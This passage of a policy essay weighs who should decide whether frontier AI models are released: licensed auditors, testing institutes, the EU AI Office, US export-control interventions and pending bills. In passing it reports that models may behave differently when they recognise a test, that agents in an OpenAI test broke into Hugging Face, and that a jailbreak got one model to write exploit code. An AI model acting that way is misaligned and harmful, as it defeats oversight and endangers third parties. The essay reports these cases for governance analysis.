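A government could give auditors real power by licensing them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum level of some risk, and license private regulators that could show they achieved those results. Each AI developer would have to hire one of these regulators. Competition would encourage the regulators to find cheaper and better methods, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that became lax.

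SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed a voluntary scheme in which state-approved private bodies would certify AI models. A developer that obtained a certificate would have gained some protection from lawsuits over harm its model caused. This protection would have given developers a reason to take part, but it also meant that certification, unlike expert advice to a British defence project, would have relieved them of some of their responsibility.

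Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, because governments have trouble hiring enough specialists and keeping up with the technology. They also dislike giving any single institution so much power over AI. Their "auditor of auditors" would resemble the American body that supervises the auditors of public companies. It would need government approval for its standards and could revoke a poor auditor's accreditation.

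All of these schemes depend on the supervisor being able to recognise a poor audit before a disaster exposes it. Decades without a very rare catastrophe would be almost no evidence of the auditors' competence. The supervisor would have to inspect the audits directly, and so would need many of the specialists that governments were assumed to lack.

### The certified breast implants

Many medical devices already need private certification to be sold in Europe, and this system failed badly in the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant manufacturer. PIP needed a certificate from an approved private body to sell its implants in the EU. It hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, which approved its design file and quality system.

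PIP had obtained approval for implants containing medical-grade silicone, but filled many of them with cheaper industrial silicone. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times and announced every visit in advance. PIP's employees hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. TÜV Rheinland did not examine the company's business records or have any implants tested. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants were rupturing too often. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received the implants.

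TÜV Rheinland, unlike METR, had the power to keep the implants off the market, but it did not know there was a reason to use it. Testing a few implants would probably have revealed the problem, and would have been much more useful than eight announced visits to the factory. If half of the implants contained industrial silicone, a laboratory analysing five bought at random from hospitals would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one that did (1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97).

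The law had not clearly required that test. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifying body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. TÜV Rheinland argued that it had done its job and that PIP had deceived it too. French courts disagreed about its liability, and a Paris appeal court found it negligent in 2021, eleven years after the implants left the market. The EU has since required unannounced audits of manufacturers at least once every five years.

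An AI auditor working at AAL-1 would, like TÜV Rheinland, rely heavily on what the company chose to show it. Unlike the silicone in an implant, an AI model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so even an honest company may be unable to give its auditor a representative sample. In March 2026, METR (2026) doubted for this reason that Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 was sensitive enough.

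The PIP case shows that a certificate can make matters worse if it reassures surgeons and patients who would otherwise have asked more questions. It does not show that certification is useless, since other certifiers presumably rejected poor products that nobody heard about, and better rules would have made this fraud much harder.

### Who pays the auditor?

PIP paid TÜV Rheinland, and companies usually pay their financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues blame the audit failures at Enron and Wirecard partly on auditors that earned most of their revenue from a few large clients. This is hard to avoid in frontier AI, which has only a few developers. An auditor that specialised in them could lose much of its income by refusing one certificate.

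Suppose a contract with a developer is worth £50 million to an auditor over ten years, and refusing a certificate carries a 50% chance of losing it. Refusing then costs the auditor £25 million on average. If the auditor grants the certificate and a catastrophe follows, it can lose no more than it owns, say £100 million. On money alone, the auditor should refuse only if it thinks the chance of a catastrophe is above 25%. These figures are invented, and they leave out conscience and the value of a good reputation. Stricter liability would barely help, because the auditor, like the developer, could not pay for a catastrophe.

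Changing who pays the auditor would help more. If a public body chose the auditor and paid it from a levy on all developers, the auditor would lose no money by refusing to accept a deficit. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on such alternatives. They also recommend standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit.

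Auditors can have social as well as financial ties to AI companies. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, arguing that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the conflict-of-interest rules for accountants, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has.

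The criticism of METR's social ties is fair, but such ties seem hard to avoid entirely while so few people understand these models. METR has also published several findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. The criticism that evaluators lack authority is stronger. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, which makes dismissing one more embarrassing but does not give an evaluator the right to stay.

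### What an auditor could add

The best argument for auditors is that, unlike executives and directors, they can work inside several competing companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If an executive defended a release by claiming that a rival's model was more dangerous, an auditor who had seen both models could say whether that was true, provided that the auditor didn't reveal the rival's secrets.

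Auditors therefore do well on knowledge when they get enough access, and could do reasonably well on independence if someone other than the developer paid them. They do worse on control. An auditor who only gives opinions cannot stop a model from being released or used. An auditor with the power to certify could block a release, but Anthropic thinks its models are more likely to cause catastrophic harm when used inside the company than after release, so certification would have to be compulsory for internal use too. Even then, an auditor, unlike the developer, could not redesign a model's training to close a gap.

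Accountability is also weak. An auditor can lose its licence or its reputation, which matters a good deal to a specialist firm, but both penalties are far smaller than the harm in the worst cases. Brundage and colleagues want some legal protection for auditors who work in good faith, since few people would take the job if one honest mistake could ruin them. They would protect only auditors who follow good practice, so that someone can still be held liable.

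The mandate test is the hardest for auditors to pass. Accountants check a company's accounts against rules recognised by a public body. There is no comparable standard for how safe an AI model must be, and Cotra thinks companies' present claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. An auditor who had to certify that a model was safe enough would first have to choose the standard, and skill at finding gaps in evidence does not give the auditor the authority to do that. A government licence would supply some of the missing authority, but only if the government also set the limit the auditor had to apply.

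## Should a government body decide?

A government can set one limit on risk for every developer and stop a company that exceeds it, which no auditor can do. But the public bodies that specialise in testing AI models generally have no power to refuse a release. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to stop two models, without publishing the standard it applied.

### Institutes that test models

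The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government's science and technology department. It tests models by agreement with their developers, often before release, but has no legal power to keep a model off the market. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, also tests models before release on a voluntary basis, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

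Both institutes can therefore only advise. This has some merit, because a developer has less reason to hide a weakness from testers who cannot punish it. But the developer can stop cooperating at any time, and a worrying result has no effect unless somebody with authority acts on it.

### The European Union's arrangement

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm across the EU. They can show compliance by following the July 2025 code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duty also applies to developers who don't sign.

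Under the code, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. It writes its own criteria, explains why they are suitable, and assesses the model against them with a safety margin. It may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. It reports its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but does not need the office's approval. Similarly, a company that changes the railway signs its own declaration.

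The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents, and if they do not show whether the developer has complied, it can test the model. If its tests raise a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

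These powers suit assurance deficits better than the railway rules do, because the AI Office can run its own checks when the evidence is thin, without first demonstrating a danger as Britain's rail regulator must. But the powers are only four months old, so there is little experience of how readily the office will use them. The office also acts after the developer has decided, when millions of people may already be using the model.

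### The American interventions of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. President Trump responded on 2 June with *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). The order has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber abilities. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that it gives no authority to create a mandatory licensing requirement.

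The tests cover only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that was badly misaligned, would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

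According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter contained no details of the government's concern, and officials had given the company only verbal evidence. The concern was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

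Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests.

On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

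OpenAI was meanwhile preparing to release GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed, but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". After further talks, the administration gave the wider release a "green light", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

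### Who accepted what

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it openly accepted a residual assurance deficit. Testers from the company, the US government, AISI and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic said somebody would probably find one eventually. It relied on making a jailbreak hard to find and on monitoring that would catch successful attackers quickly.

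An invented example shows how large this gap could be. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes an average of 20,000 hours of skilled effort to find, and the testers spent 5,000 hours. By the formula used earlier for the military fuel seal, the testers had a 78% chance of finding nothing. If attackers spend 100,000 hours on the released model, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. Whether that matters depends on the monitoring, which is harder to test before release.

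The government intervened over a much smaller gap. The Amazon technique was narrow, and the new filter dealt with it. When Lutnick lifted the controls, nobody had shown that a universal jailbreak did not exist, so the government in effect tolerated the larger gap by allowing the model's return. It may have examined that gap privately, but it published no reasoning about it.

| Decision | Who made it | Evidence | Stated standard |
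|---|---|---|---|
| Release Fable 5, 9 June | Anthropic | Thousands of hours of testing | Risk comparable to that of models already in use |
| Suspend foreign access, 12 June | Department of Commerce | A report of one narrow jailbreak | None in the letter, according to Anthropic |
| Lift the controls, 30 June | The commerce secretary | Work with Anthropic on a new filter, which CAISI tested | "Alignment" with US interests, in Lutnick's words |
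| Limit GPT-5.6, then release it on 9 July | OpenAI, at the administration's request and then with its approval | A preview of the models' abilities, followed by weeks of talks | None published |

Lutnick's phrase, from a social media post quoted by Bove (2026), could cover almost anything, from resistance to jailbreaks to the political tone of a model's answers. Fortune (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describing a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the treasury secretary. The exchange may have improved the safeguards, but a negotiated decision is hard to check against a standard afterwards.

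Most of what the public knows about the Fable 5 evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the order was a mistake. The government may have had classified reasons for acting. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the department that issued the order, so the department could in principle have asked it to compare Fable 5 with other models first.

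### Was this licensing?

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare. He had argued in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the steps together created a licence, though no single step did, because no developer could treat a government request as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June, before OpenAI got its go-ahead.

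Formally, there is no such system. Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully require permits for AI models without a statute authorizing them, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. The executive order cites no such statute. The framework that followed in August is voluntary, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a description of it as a "pre-release cooperation mechanism".

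Conner has the stronger argument about the effect. For 18 days Anthropic needed an export licence in the ordinary legal sense. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter in which Lutnick told the company that a licence was "no longer required". Britain's nuclear regulator also relies on companies' promises to wait for its permission, and keeps its legal powers in reserve. Unlike Anthropic, though, a nuclear licensee can read the conditions of its licence and the principles inspectors will use to judge its safety case.

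American developers outside the process cannot read the equivalent framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. According to Conner, it was still an open question in October which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops a developer from sharing a model with other governments.

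### Where the proposals put the burden of proof

Congress is considering three bills that would replace this arrangement with a statutory one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December.

The MONITOR Act is the strictest about release, because developers would need approval before releasing a model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

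The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original version, which relied on independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with requirements that varied with the developer's size. Without a binding standard, a regulator who blocked a model would have to explain why it was too dangerous when no rule defined the term.

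Anthropic has supported several arrangements. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that government should be able to "block or deter" dangerous deployments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this with an OpenAI proposal in which the evaluator could not block anything. But under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October, the government could stop a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

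A month later, by contrast, Anthropic's chief executive proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Amodei also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists this wait among the plan's five principles as a "speed limit" intended to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

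The most detailed plan is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August. Developers would write their own safety frameworks, but a federal regulator would set minimum standards and judge whether each framework was adequate. Licensed private verifiers might eventually help check that companies follow their frameworks, but they would never judge adequacy, which ARI treats as a public policy decision. The rules would cover models that a company uses only internally as well as those it releases.

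*The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional example by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes a developer called Unicorn AI. Government specialists get 30 days to test its new model with the safeguards removed, to see what it can do. If they find nothing, the company may deploy the model. In the story, they find that the model crosses a threshold for cyberattacks, though Unicorn's own tests had placed it just below. Unicorn still thinks its safeguards are good enough, but it stops using the model internally while the two sides settle the matter, as its own framework requires.

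ARI reserves emergency orders for dangers that the standards did not foresee. A senior official could halt development or recall a model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was happening or imminent.

The proposals differ most when evidence is missing, for example when evaluators run out of difficult tests, as METR did with Mythos 5, and cannot tell whether a model has a dangerous ability.

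| Proposal | Who decides | What probably happens if the tests are inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, before release | The regulator can withhold approval, so the model waits |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The developer, unless the regulator blocks the model | The developer can go ahead, but evaluators inside the company can keep looking |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | The developer, unless the regulator blocks the model | The developer can go ahead |
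| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer, unless a court agrees to stop it | The developer can go ahead, because nobody can show an imminent catastrophe |
| Amodei's November plan | The developer, unless the government blocks the model | It depends on how much evidence the government needs for a block |
| ARI's blueprint | The developer, within standards set and checked by the regulator | The developer can go ahead after 30 days, unless a safeguard is in dispute |

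Anthropic's draft would have recreated the weakness of the railway rules. ARI's default is better but still risky. ARI has a good reason for its deadline, since "a gate without a timetable is an indefinite hold". But if evaluators find nothing in 30 days, the model could be safe or their tests could have been too easy. It would be safer to let the deadline run only if the evaluators could state that their tests could find the danger.

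MONITOR puts the burden on the developer, as aviation certification and nuclear permissions do. It also has the usual drawback of a veto, since a nervous official may delay a useful model for months.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The phrase describes rules or regulators that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. For example, a large developer could benefit from expensive safety rules if the rules kept smaller competitors out.

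Amodei (2026) noted in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that Anthropic supports regulation even when critics accuse it of seeking rules that would disadvantage smaller competitors. This reply concerns the company's motives, which outsiders cannot check. A better reply is that many of the proposals exempt small companies. ARI's blueprint would apply only to a developer that has started training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in a year. The charge still has some force, because a company that had just crossed these thresholds would face the full rules just as it began to compete with the leaders, which would already have the staff to comply.

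Companies can also capture a rule by weakening it. The leaked Anthropic bill is a better example of this than the November plan, because the bill would have made it hard for the government to stop Anthropic. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked the Senate to have the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. ARI accepts that developers would still have to supply much of the technical knowledge, but it distinguishes advising on a standard from writing it.

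A regulator can also be captured slowly. ARI wants a permanent team of government examiners inside each large developer, where they would learn which tests are rigorous and which are for show. To keep the examiners independent, ARI would rotate them and restrict job moves between the government and the developers. Anthropic has promised to provide staff and computing power for the government to test its models. Government testers need both, but they would be more independent if they did not depend on the company's goodwill to get them.

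### What courts can do

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

The suit may reveal why OpenAI let the test continue after its staff had, according to Not For Private Gain, noticed suspicious activity. A court can order a company to hand over documents and can question the people who made such a decision. If the case goes to trial, a judge or jury may have to decide whether it was reasonable to continue the test. Other developers would learn something about how much uncertainty the law lets them accept.

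As with British military duty holders, however, the court rules only after the harm has occurred, often years later, and its ruling covers only that case.

Courts can also review a decision to stop a model. This protects developers from arbitrary officials, and the Center for American Progress wants it for any government restriction on AI. But officials are more likely to have to defend a refusal in court than an approval. A company that cannot release its model loses money and has a clear reason to sue, while someone the model might harm in the future would usually struggle to bring a case. Requiring officials to publish their reasons for both refusals and approvals would partly correct this imbalance.

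American courts may also have to decide whether the Constitution's protection of free speech limits licensing. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether a model's weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should protect speech either way.

### Expertise and political pressure

Governments have a stronger mandate than anyone else because voters can remove them. The American interventions had a weaker mandate than this suggests, however, because officials applied export law to a question Congress had never settled.

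A government body would find the knowledge test harder to pass. The NSA knows things about attackers that no developer does, but the Fable 5 order suggests that such knowledge may not reach the people making the decision. If Anthropic's tests were right, the department stopped a widely used model because of something that much weaker models could do. ARI thinks a government could keep enough deep expertise but would struggle with the volume of work as the number of developers and models grew. It suggests hiring through a national laboratory, which can pay more than an ordinary agency.

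The order also did not give full control over the models. It applied to foreign nationals, so Anthropic's American staff could apparently have kept using both models inside the company, where Anthropic considers catastrophic harm more likely. A power designed for AI could cover internal use, as ARI's blueprint would.

The most serious objection to leaving the decision with ministers or a president is that they may not be independent. A government does not earn a developer's profits, but it may want its own country's companies to beat foreign competitors, buy their models for its armed forces, or dislike their executives. A spokesman for the Department of Commerce described the partial release of Mythos 5 as a way to keep America both secure and "the global leader in AI". Similarly, NASA's wish for a second spacecraft provider affected its judgement of Starliner.

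The Center for American Progress adds that the administration was fighting Anthropic in court over a separate attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". It accepts that the June order may have been legitimate but objects that nobody can tell, because the same secrecy would hide an honest decision and a vindictive one. It imagines an administration giving its own party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other party. The James Madison Institute, whose politics are very different, also fears that a president who can delay a company's revenue will extract concessions on what the company's models may output.

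These arguments apply more to unlimited discretion than to government. An official who has to apply a published test, give reasons and face an appeal is less able to reward friends. Secrecy also weakens accountability, because legislators cannot question a decision they know nothing about. Several senators had to write to the administration for basic information about its framework. Some details, such as a working jailbreak, have to stay secret, but that does not justify withholding the criteria for stopping a model or the name of the person who decides.

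### People in other countries

A national government has no mandate from foreigners, as the June order showed unusually clearly. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes, from a British perspective, how an American official cut off access for everyone who was not American. Foreign customers had no vote on the decision to cut off access or to restore the model with its remaining gaps.

Other governments can partly protect their own markets. The EU could make a developer withdraw a model from sale in Europe, but the same model might still help someone elsewhere attack a European hospital. The American framework has a similar limit. A source told Axios that it works because companies want to stay in the government's "good graces", and that China "doesn't care about that". The framework also does not restrict open models after their release. A government that held back its own companies' models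 might therefore send some users to foreign models with weaker safeguards, but it would still prevent the harm that only the stronger, withheld models could do.

Governments could share evidence while each made its own decision. AISI helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before an American company released it, which gave Britain some knowledge of a model whose release it could not block. If the unpublished framework does prevent developers from sharing models with other governments, Britain could lose this source of knowledge.
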